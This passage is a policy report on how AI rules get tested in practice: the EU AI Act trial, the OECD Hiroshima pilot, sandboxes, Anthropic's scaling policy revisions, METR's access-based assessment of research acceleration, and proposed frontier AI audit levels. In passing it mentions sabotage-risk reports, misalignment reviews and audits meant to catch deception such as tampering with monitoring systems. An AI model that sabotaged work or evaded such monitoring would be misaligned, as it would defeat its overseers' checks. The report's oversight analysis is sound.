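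Participants found misuse by other people particularly hard to foresee. LearnerShape, which builds infrastructure for other companies' applications, could not anticipate many of the expected uses of its product, let alone the improper ones. Yet when the organisers described a police facial recognition tool that clients later used on dates and at parties, most participants thought its developer could have foreseen this. They had the benefit of hindsight, as would a regulator judging a company after an accident.

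The organisers also asked how much risk would be acceptable in a system that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. Some participants would tolerate a small bias if the system outperformed humans or if people could appeal. Others would accept no risk unless a human took part in the decision. None of the conditions Andrade and Zarra list includes a probability of harm. SaferAI's scorers found the same omission in the frameworks of much larger companies.

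Participants felt able to describe their systems in the documentation the draft required, but expected this to take too much work. Forty respondents split evenly on whether they understood how much detail to give about development methods. For AI built into products, the draft required photographs or illustrations of external features and "internal layout". A participant from the language services company Translated, whose software displays a ranking on a dashboard, called this "completely obscure".

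Companies also could not obtain some of the required information. A company that builds on somebody else's pre-trained model may not know what data went into it. The provider has to document other facts, such as the system's limitations, before putting the system on the market, but these may become apparent only when people start using it.

Andrade and Zarra attribute some of these difficulties to how detailed the draft was. But participants also wanted templates, metrics and more guidance, which would add detail. The draft seems to have listed many headings with too little explanation of what to write under each.

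On transparency, most of the 37 respondents were at least somewhat confident that they could make a system's output understandable to users, though a substantial minority were not. They thought day-to-day use should require little technical skill but expected the person overseeing a high-risk system to have at least average skill. Andrade and Zarra suggested that the Act separate these roles more clearly. For example, a doctor may need to know why a system gave a particular result, while the hospital's risk manager needs to know how often the system is wrong.

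### From "free of errors" to "the best extent possible"

Participants objected most strongly to the requirements that data be "free of errors" and "complete", which they considered unrealistic. They considered it feasible to use relevant and representative data, and agreed less about whether data could have "appropriate statistical properties". Their objection would be persuasive even without a survey, because a hospital with a million patient records will have some typing mistakes, and a literal reading of the draft would rule out the whole data set.

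The organisers also showed participants a softer version from the European Parliament. The adopted Act contains similar wording.

| Text | What it requires of the data |
|---|---|
| Commission draft, 2021 | Free of errors and complete |
| Parliament's version, as shown in the trial | Free of errors to the best extent possible, given the state of the art, and as complete as possible |
| Adopted Act, 2024 | To the best extent possible, free of errors and complete in view of the system's intended purpose |

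The new wording removes an impossible requirement but makes compliance harder to judge. Participants had already disagreed about whether Parliament's version was an improvement, because they did not know what counted as the best possible. A respondent from the law firm Tgs Baltic warned that companies could easily manipulate such criteria, and that critics could just as easily use them to disqualify a data set. The reference to intended purpose helps address an objection from the self-driving company Wayve that data can be complete for one use and inadequate for another.

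Open Loop's page *Artificial Intelligence Act* claims that the 2024 Act incorporated many of the programme's key recommendations. The softer data wording did not originate in the trial, since Parliament had proposed it before participants saw it. *Testing the EU's AI Act's Effectiveness With the Open Loop Initiative*, Meta's own summary by Andrade and Zarra, attributes the "best effort" approach to Parliament. Open Loop's other examples include sandboxes and duties that vary with the level of risk, both already in the Commission's draft. The trial's findings may still have given negotiators another reason to prefer the softer text. A lead negotiator for Parliament spoke at the opening event, and other members of Parliament were among the programme's partners and observers.

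Companies have not yet shown whether they can meet even the revised requirement. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

### How much the answers prove

The main weakness of the 2022 trial is that participants mostly said what they could do without having to do it. One stated aim was to test whether they could draw up the required technical documentation, but the organisers only asked how confident they were that they could. Andrade and Zarra concluded that there was "little doubt" that providers could meet the requirement to describe their system's intended purpose, because 77% of 48 respondents agreed that they could. They also did not check whether each participant had assigned itself the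 correct role under the draft.

The trial would have been more convincing if each company had documented a real product and recorded the hours this took. Officials from Estonia or Malta, who were already partners, could then have judged whether the documentation was good enough. This would have required more than three weeks and probably fewer companies.

Participation also varied. The organisers received 53 answers on data quality but only 37 on transparency. The other 16 respondents may have been busy, but the results don't rule out that they found transparency too difficult. In that case, the answers received would overstate how confident respondents were. For example, if 28 of the 37 had felt confident, the share would be 76% among those who answered but only 53% among all 53.

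We can learn little about frontier AI from this sample. Of the 53 participating organisations, 42 had fewer than 50 employees and only four had more than 250. The participants included two law firms and a university, but none of the leading frontier developers. The draft also had no chapter on general-purpose models, which the Council and Parliament added later, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains. The trial therefore tested rules that a recruitment software company might face and left out the duties that now apply to frontier developers.

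Meta's involvement is another reason for caution. It helped design the trial, ran it and had a commercial interest in the outcome, and two members of its policy staff wrote up the results. In the recruitment exercise, the open-source software comes from a "social technology company", which sounds a lot like Meta, the original developer of the machine learning framework PyTorch. Few participants thought that company should be responsible. A neutral organiser might have got the same answer, but it might also have asked a different question.

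Meta offered participants talks with its PyTorch and AI research teams, and offered advertising credits on its platforms to some of those who continued to the next phase. Companies that would bear the cost of a law also have an incentive to exaggerate how hard it would be to follow. But Open Loop published the participants' names and attributed quotations to their companies, which gave them a reason to appear competent. Several participants sell AI governance tools and could gain customers from a strict law. These incentives could bias answers either way, so readers can't correct for them by assuming that every answer was too negative. The specific objections are more trustworthy than the confidence ratings because readers can check them against the draft.

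### NIST's guidance on generative AI

Open Loop's later work in the United States dealt with AI closer to the models that frontier developers build. *Generative AI Risk Management* describes a programme that Open Loop ran with the consulting firm Accenture to try out NIST's risk management framework. In its first phase, from January to April 2024, 40 companies worked on red-teaming and on ways to reduce the risks of AI-generated content. The companies included start-ups, firms that assess other companies' AI, and established multinationals.

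A second report, in November 2024, gathered the views of companies that had analysed NIST's draft profile for generative AI and begun to apply it. They wanted NIST to define who does what in the AI supply chain, and international standards to leave room for decisions that depend on how a company uses AI. European participants had also asked for clearer roles, so this problem does not seem limited to the EU's wording, although the same organisation ran both trials. NIST had issued the final profile in July, so any comments that Open Loop had not already passed on could influence only a later version.

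In October 2024, NIST also had about 40 researchers spend two days looking for ways to break real AI systems. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that the results were never published.

### The Hiroshima reporting pilot

In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large economies, adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of its Hiroshima AI Process. It then asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, for a way to monitor whether companies followed the code. The OECD helped draft a questionnaire about companies' practices and tested it from July to September 2024.

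Twenty organisations in ten countries took part in the pilot, according to the OECD's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024). They ranged from large technology companies to start-ups, universities and consultancies that audit AI. Some of the world's largest developers of advanced AI were involved, according to an OECD announcement reprinted in African Eye Report's *OECD Launches Global Framework to Monitor Application of G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. Their involvement makes the pilot more relevant to frontier AI than the 2022 trial. The OECD kept the responses confidential to encourage candour, so outsiders can't tell whether a frontier developer and a start-up had the same difficulties.

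Participants praised the questionnaire's broad coverage and close fit with the code, but wanted changes. In *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), the G7 promised to streamline the text, compare it with other reporting schemes and build an online form. The finished version opened in February 2025 with 39 questions in seven sections. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examines the first 24 public reports, so readers can see how some of the participants' requests turned out.

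| Request in the pilot | Organisations out of 20 | What happened in the public reports |
|---|---|---|
| Combine repetitive questions | 14 | About a third of reports referred readers back to earlier answers |
| Allow more flexible formatting, such as links | 13 | A third linked extensively to outside material |
| Give clearer instructions, with word limits and examples | 12 | There were no page limits, and reports ran from 9 to 60 pages |
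| Explain terms such as "advanced AI systems" | 9 | The OECD's definition would cover almost any AI system |

Some of the repetition, unclear instructions and vague terms remained after the pilot. Companies were unsure whether to describe their whole organisation or particular AI systems. Thirteen described the organisation, one focused more on specific models, and the other ten did both. Bogen and colleagues recommended that the OECD publish short examples of good answers, which pilot participants had already requested in 2024.

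Large developers could save some work by linking to policies they had already published. But some companies used links in place of an answer, which made their reports harder to compare, and a company can later change or delete the linked page. A pilot made up mostly of organisations that might have to fill in the form is a good way to find out what annoys them, but it is less likely to show what a customer or regulator needs from the answers.

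The OECD's list of improvements that pilot participants wanted does not mention verification. Bogen and colleagues later found that companies often failed to distinguish current practices from plans, and rarely gave figures to support claims about their testing. The OECD explains in *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that it checks whether every question has an answer and whether the links work, but does not verify the substance.

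The OECD estimated that the first version would take three to four hours to complete, depending on how easily a company could gather the information. That seems optimistic for a 60-page report, though a company could reuse existing text.

The OECD launched version 2.0 in May 2026, after a second pilot that involved organisations from seven countries. OECD (2026) describes a simpler form that separates model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications notes that the new form combines multiple-choice questions with written answers, whereas the first relied on free text. Bogen and colleagues had recommended both changes in January, based on the public reports. Multiple-choice answers will be easier to compare, but a company can tick a box without explaining what it does.

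Participation may also grow. The Japanese ministry counted 25 organisations that had reported by 1 May 2026 and 57 that had pledged to use the new version. The OECD's list includes OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon.

### A procurement standard in search of a trial

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also writes technical standards, drafted P3119 to help public agencies buy AI systems and wanted to try it on real government purchases. The draft covered five tasks, from defining the problem to monitoring the contract, and included a scoring guide for judging vendors' claims.

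Gisele Waters and Cari Miller, who led the working group, described their plan in a 2024 article for IEEE Spectrum. An agency would apply the draft to a past or future purchase, and the group would compare the result with the agency's usual procedure. This would have been a stronger test than Open Loop's survey because officials would have had to use the scoring guide and contract terms on an actual purchase.

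The group struggled to find a partner. It approached 12 agencies, all of which were interested in buying AI responsibly. After several months of meetings, an agency representing the EU and a consortium of British local councils looked promising, but both needed lengthy approvals. Waters and Miller were still negotiating when they wrote the article, and they expected IEEE to publish the standard within months. The 177-page standard came out on 23 May 2025 (IEEE, 2025). There is no public record of a completed trial before then.

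The difficulty of arranging trials is some evidence about whether standards are workable, but mostly about whether testing them is. Agencies that lack the staff or authority for a trial may also struggle with a 177-page standard, but they could find it easier to adopt a finished document than to get permission for an experiment.

### Regulatory sandboxes under the AI Act

Waters and Miller called their planned trial a regulatory sandbox. In the AI Act, the term means a controlled setting where a company develops and tests an AI system under an authority's supervision before putting it on the market. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* explains that the company can use records from the sandbox as evidence of compliance. If it follows the authority's guidance in good faith, it also avoids administrative fines for violations during the test. It remains liable for any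 harm to other people.

A sandbox is meant mainly to help the company, but it can also test the law. A supervisor may discover that a requirement makes no sense for a particular product, and national authorities must report their results and lessons to the EU's AI Office each year. A sandbox could also help with the documentation problem that Open Loop's participants raised, by letting a company learn a system's limitations in realistic use before it has to describe them for the market. Almost all of those participants liked the idea of sandboxes, although they wanted legal certainty and protection from enforcement.

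Few countries have had much chance to learn from these trials. According to the German trade article *Regulatory Sandbox*, the European Commission and Spain began a pilot in October 2022 and presented first results in the second half of 2023. In summer 2025, Spain still had the EU's only fully working AI sandbox, and 16 member states had announced no official plans. The 27 member states still had only one in May 2026, according to The Regulatory Review. That month, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the deadline for setting up sandboxes from August 2026 to August 2027.

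Supporters of such trials often cite the sandbox that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority set up for financial technology, whose participants raised significantly more capital than comparable companies. But raising more capital doesn't show that a regulator's rules are clear or that companies can follow them.

The Commission's draft rules for AI sandboxes would admit only systems that are not yet on the market. A frontier developer could not use a sandbox to test a model it had already released, and might hesitate to delay a launch for supervised testing. A start-up with a medical product has more to gain from months of free advice. If mostly small companies join, the lessons will have the same limitation as Open Loop's.

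EU governments are also still working out how to learn from sandboxes in general. In September 2026 the Commission proposed a recommendation on them, which Divissenko sees as an attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up (*National Regulatory Sandboxes*, 2026). Member states agreed on common principles on 4 December, according to The Brussels Times (*Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*). The non-binding recommendation includes guidance on collecting and analysing results, and encourages joint work on how to evaluate the sandboxes themselves.

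## Anthropic's safety policy in use

Anthropic has worked under its own frontier AI framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since September 2023. SaferAI's scorers gave it the highest mark of the twelve frameworks they assessed, but they could only read the text. Anthropic's staff had to apply it to models the company was building and wanted to sell, which let them find out whether a requirement was unclear or impossible to meet. The weakness of this evidence is that most of it comes from Anthropic, which wrote the policy, had to follow it and judged its own compliance.

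The original policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a set of safeguards. A model that crossed a capability threshold needed a stricter set. ASL-3 was mainly a defence against people with modest resources who might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and deliberately left the higher levels for later.

### Four missed requirements

In October 2024, Anthropic published version 2.0 of the policy and a list of four ways it had fallen short of version 1.0.

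| What version 1.0 required | What Anthropic did | How it responded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities every three months | Finished a round three days late | Clarified the interval and extended it to six months |
| Specified placeholder tasks for testing autonomy | Switched to tasks it considered better without amending the policy | Removed the ambiguity about whether it had to amend the policy |
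| Tests that bring out what a model can do | Left out some basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step | Began tracking such gaps systematically |
| A safety margin that would cover a sixfold scale-up | Relied on rough predictions in one domain | Noted the problem in the new policy |

Of the four problems, only the sixfold margin was beyond Anthropic's abilities. The company had wanted to know in advance whether a larger model would be dangerous, but it could not predict this confidently with its techniques. A scorer reading version 1.0 would probably have given Anthropic credit for committing to a number. Clearer wording or better organisation could have prevented the other three.

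Anthropic judged that all four compliance lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and a better way of tracking its compliance. Better tracking is an obvious remedy for a late test, but doubling the interval between tests to six months after missing a deadline by three days seems generous. Anthropic argues that the delay produced better tests and that a short interval encourages rushed ones. Testing less often in exchange for better tests is reasonable if models don't change much in six months.

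### Changes around the first ASL-3 model

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. On 14 May it had narrowed what the ASL-3 security standard covers. The standard already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. Anthropic described this as a minor revision in its log, without explaining why it was necessary.

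A second complaint, made in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, concerned Anthropic's 2023 commitment to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the commitment had also covered "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model approaching the next level, and the current policy did not include them. The main version history did not mention that Anthropic had dropped the commitment, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page did.

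These changes are harder to defend as lessons from experience than the ones in the table. Anthropic had explained what went wrong with its testing interval, so readers could judge whether the remedy was suitable, but it did not describe trying and failing to protect a model against insiders. It may have had good reasons for these changes, since a skilled employee with legitimate access is much harder to stop than an outside hacker. Given the timing, though, readers may suspect that the company adjusted the standard to what it could already meet.

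### The 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 (24 February 2026) replaced most of this structure. In a post explaining the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) counted ASL-3 as a success. It said that it had implemented the safeguards at reasonable cost, and that the need to comply had pushed it to develop better classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. This is unusually direct evidence that a written requirement was feasible and changed what a developer did.

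The capability thresholds had worked less well. Anthropic found them "far more ambiguous" than it had anticipated. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that the risk was high either. The company supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies finish.

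Anthropic had the same difficulty with AI research. Earlier in February it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating entry-level research work, but it acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on subjective assessments more than it would like. It therefore wrote a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, without first settling whether the policy required one.

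Other requirements looked out of reach for a single company. Anthropic cited a study by the research organisation RAND that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need government help. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat their purpose.

Version 3.0 of the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic lists its goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and calls them public targets rather than hard commitments. Every three to six months, it also publishes a Risk Report on the dangers its models pose and the safeguards around them. In some circumstances, an outside expert must review the report.

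### The dispute over pausing

Anthropic's most controversial change was to drop its promise to pause if safeguards were not ready, which was central to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company argues that if careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the latest models.

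In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic had broken promises that people had relied on, and had made it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. He credited the company with announcing the change before it had to act on the old promise. In a follow-up post, he called the new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time and most of its safety requirements amount to making a "strong argument".

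Williams and Freund are more sympathetic to Anthropic. They think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow, and they value the new reports, though these still depend largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose. Their main worry is that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Mowshowitz also came to like the reports, writing in *Anthropic Risk Report* in August that he had been wrong to be sceptical, because Anthropic was disclosing alarming information it could have withheld.

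Anthropic's experience supports some of these changes much better than others. More than two years of trying to apply capability thresholds is good evidence that the thresholds were unclear. It also gives the company a reason to publish its whole risk assessment, not just whether a model crossed a threshold.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training because it had come to believe that pausing alone could make the world less safe. The promise was feasible, however expensive, since a company can stop training a model whenever it likes. Anthropic's objection was about whether pausing would be effective, which years of working under the policy had not tested. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

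The security requirements are a mixed case. A rule that requires a company to pause unless it has a certain safeguard amounts to an indefinite pause if no company can build that safeguard. Anthropic had reason to foresee this, but it had left most of the higher levels undefined, so nobody could test whether they were workable.

### A threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic also had to clarify a threshold in version 3.0 within six weeks, the one for AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". A company whose models help to build their successors could reach several other dangerous capabilities in quick succession, with little time to prepare. Readers pointed out that the wording could mean doubling the rate at which AI improves or doubling the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1, of 2 April, specified the rate at which AI improves.

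Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times their cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. Let *g* be that observed or expected rate. Let *b* be the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and *f* the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The condition is then:

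*g* ≥ 2 × max(*b*, *f*)

It must also be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automated research or engineering rather than, say, more staff or computing power. The trend must also seem likely to produce even greater acceleration if it continued.

Anthropic illustrates the doubling with an example. In a normal year, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a 3 × 3 = 9-fold "effective scaleup". Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a doubled rate means an 81-fold gain in one year. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 81 / 3 = 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years. In this example, researchers would have to improve algorithms three times as fast as usual to double the overall rate.

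The word "expect" allows Anthropic to act before the doubling shows up in its data. This is sensible, because a benchmark score measures a model after the research that produced it is finished. But it makes the threshold depend on a forecast, and the definition doesn't specify how soon the doubling has to come or how confident Anthropic must be. One team might treat the threshold as met when it thinks a doubling is fairly likely within three years, while another might wait until it is almost sure of one within six months.

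### "Less than a factor of 2"

METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's evidence on automated research and development (R&D) in May, when it reviewed that part of the company's February Risk Report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR agreed, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6 was released. It found that Anthropic's staff survey was too small and too coarse to establish much, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that AI could speed up research considerably before it could do all of the work.

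Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the threshold for automating AI research among the policy's changes since the previous report. By then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The company said that AI had significantly increased the pace of its research progress, though "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, but thought its models were a key reason the faster trend had continued.

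METR had access to the private version of Anthropic's Risk Report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), an article in the newsletter Future Shock, reports that METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version.

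"Less than a factor of 2" accurately describes 1.97, but a reader could just as easily have imagined 1.3. With the exact figure, readers would have known that Anthropic was almost at its threshold and that a small change in method could put it over. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July. They disagreed more about how much doubt the public should have heard about than about whether Anthropic had crossed it.

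### Eleven weeks of inside access

METR's wider investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October. Its staff saw test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys, and forecasts for a future model. They interviewed about 15 key employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

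Test scores are the main public evidence. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into one index, and METR estimated that since October 2025 this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at public models could have seen a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. That account no longer fits the data once the recent unreleased models are included.

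Inside access also helped METR conclude with confidence that the speed-up had not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. METR found no bottleneck likely to prevent further progress within a year, but this conclusion was tentative because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as new information came in.

The causes of the speed-up were harder to establish. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the edited text of a podcast episode on the assessment, gives METR's best guess that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its research. Employees reported large gains, but people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up, and METR found the interviews and surveys hard to interpret. The timing is consistent with AI use contributing to the speed-up, because the faster trend began around when Claude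 became able to write code for hours without help.

That estimate exposes another ambiguity in the threshold. If the rate of progress before October 2025 is set at 1, METR's central estimate of the current rate is 2. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic's current rate without AI would be about 1.2. This simple subtraction gives two answers, depending on what Anthropic means by the rate it would expect without AI.

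| Baseline | Rate without AI's help | Current rate divided by baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The trend before October 2025 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| What Anthropic would achieve today without AI | 1.2 | 1.7 |

The phrase "in the absence of significant AI contributions" seems to favour the lower figure. But under the policy, whether the doubling is substantially attributable to automation is a separate question. That question would be nearly pointless if the baseline already took out everything except AI, so its inclusion favours the higher figure. Careful readers could therefore accept all of METR's numbers and still disagree about whether Anthropic had observed a doubling. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the assessment alongside the policy, thought the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

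The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that, he took the scores to show progress only about 1.4 times as fast. METR itself warned that Anthropic's early progress may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive, and that the index concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check. It also gave reasons it might have underestimated the acceleration, including signs that some growth rates had recently risen further.

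The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had not redacted. He may well be right, but readers cannot check. The terms of the assessment allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information, and allowed METR to disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

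Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. This is a serious argument for hiding research methods, but it is less persuasive for a bare ratio such as 1.97, from which competitors would have learned very little and which METR was eventually able to publish.

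In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had assessed another part of the August report for METR in a smaller review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the report's internal version. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their review but removed nothing. METR's longer investigation had far better evidence but was much harder for outsiders to check.

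### Met on expectation

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner compared three versions of the same paragraph in its filings. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it declared that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

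The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not believe the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. But someone who read only the system card could easily have concluded that Anthropic was still below the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement of the change in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

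The filing gives little basis for checking the forecast. Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had seen forecasts for a future model but was not able to describe them. Outside experts can therefore examine the published test scores and argue about the trend, but they cannot examine the judgement on which Anthropic says it based its decision.

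The lack of evidence may matter less than usual here, because Anthropic reached the conclusion that brought it more obligations. A company trying to avoid these would have said it did not expect a doubling, which outsiders would have been equally unable to check. But Anthropic's incentives were mixed, since disclosing a risk protects a company from investors who might later sue, and rapid progress may make its shares more attractive.

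Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Version 3.4 says that the company will complete ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, examine its models' behaviour systematically, and make its internal testers better at finding ways around its safeguards than the outsiders in its bug bounty programmes. It recommends much more for the industry, including protection against malicious insiders, even a company's chief executive, but says that Anthropic "cannot commit" to following those recommendations unilaterally.

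In its filing, Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications. McCandlish had promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against its policy, with new steps on safety and security. The policy also calls for Risk Reports on progress with each planned measure, and for at least one disinterested outside expert to review the reports. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of Anthropic's board, has had to approve the company's choice of reviewer.

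## Auditors with access to company records

During its eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR used private records to answer one question, how fast the company's research was accelerating. An auditor with similar access could go through a whole safety policy and check whether staff carried out each required step, when they did so, who was responsible and what they found.

If a company promises to test every new model for hacking ability before releasing it, outsiders learn from the system card only that the company reports a test and a result. An auditor can compare the date in the test log with the release date, interview the engineer who ran the test, and find out whether the executive who approved the release had seen the result. If nobody ran the test, the auditor can ask why, whereas scorers who read only public documents can't tell whether staff forgot or couldn't work out which test the policy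 meant. Forgetting may just call for a better checklist, but confusion about which test to run means the policy has a fault.

### A proposal for frontier AI audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) sets out a plan for such audits. Under its definition, independent experts with deep, secure access to non-public information verify specific claims, such as how much computing power a company used in training. They also evaluate the company's systems and practices against relevant standards, including the law, industry best practice and the company's own policies. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that already evaluate AI models, including METR and the non-profit Transluce, so they have some interest in the demand for audits.

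Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the whole company, because an accurate finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. Auditors might approve a company's best-known product and never see an internal research model with fewer safeguards. A finding can also go out of date within days if the company gives the same model a new tool or loosens a filter. Safeguards on a public product also do little if thieves can copy the model's weights from the computers that trained it.

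The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. They do not measure how safe the company is, since an auditor could conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
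| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Samples of training and testing logs; records of decisions, incidents and computing power; interviews across departments | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | All models and training data; internal safety communications; authority to examine any decision | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring systems |
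| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; unannounced inspections; several independent audit teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At the two lower levels, AAL-1 and AAL-2, auditors mostly look for mistakes and carelessness. At AAL-3 and AAL-4 they also try to rule out deception, which costs far more. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000–$600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could each cost several million dollars a year.

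They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-1 was already feasible in January, and they count METR's earlier review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of 2026. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with large investments. AAL-4 is meant for situations where the parties have almost no trust in each other, such as checking whether the United States and China are keeping an agreement on AI safety.

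### One requirement at four levels

A hypothetical developer promises to test every model for hacking ability before deployment and to let a safety committee block the release of any model that scores too high.

In an AAL-1 audit, the auditors run their own hacking tests on one model, read the company's account of its tests and interview the person in charge. They might discover that the model can write working attack code when the company had reported that it couldn't. But they mostly rely on the company's word for the date of its own test and the committee's decision. Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusion for this level is that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This finding about the model is useful, but it doesn't establish that the developer kept its promise.

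AAL-2 auditors can check whether the company kept its promise. They read the test logs and the committee's records, repeat some of the tests to check the results, and question staff about how the committee makes decisions in practice. They also compare statistical patterns in the models' outputs to confirm that customers are using the model the company tested. They could then conclude that the company followed its release procedure "for this deployment".

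Those three words matter, because AAL-2 auditors examine only a sample. Suppose the developer deployed 40 model versions in a year and skipped the test for four of them. If *N* is the number of versions, *k* the number untested and *n* the number the auditors examine at random, the chance that they miss every untested version is

C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With five versions in the sample, the chance is 57%. With 15 it falls to 14%. If the company picks the sample, it can simply leave out the four untested versions, and the calculation is worthless.

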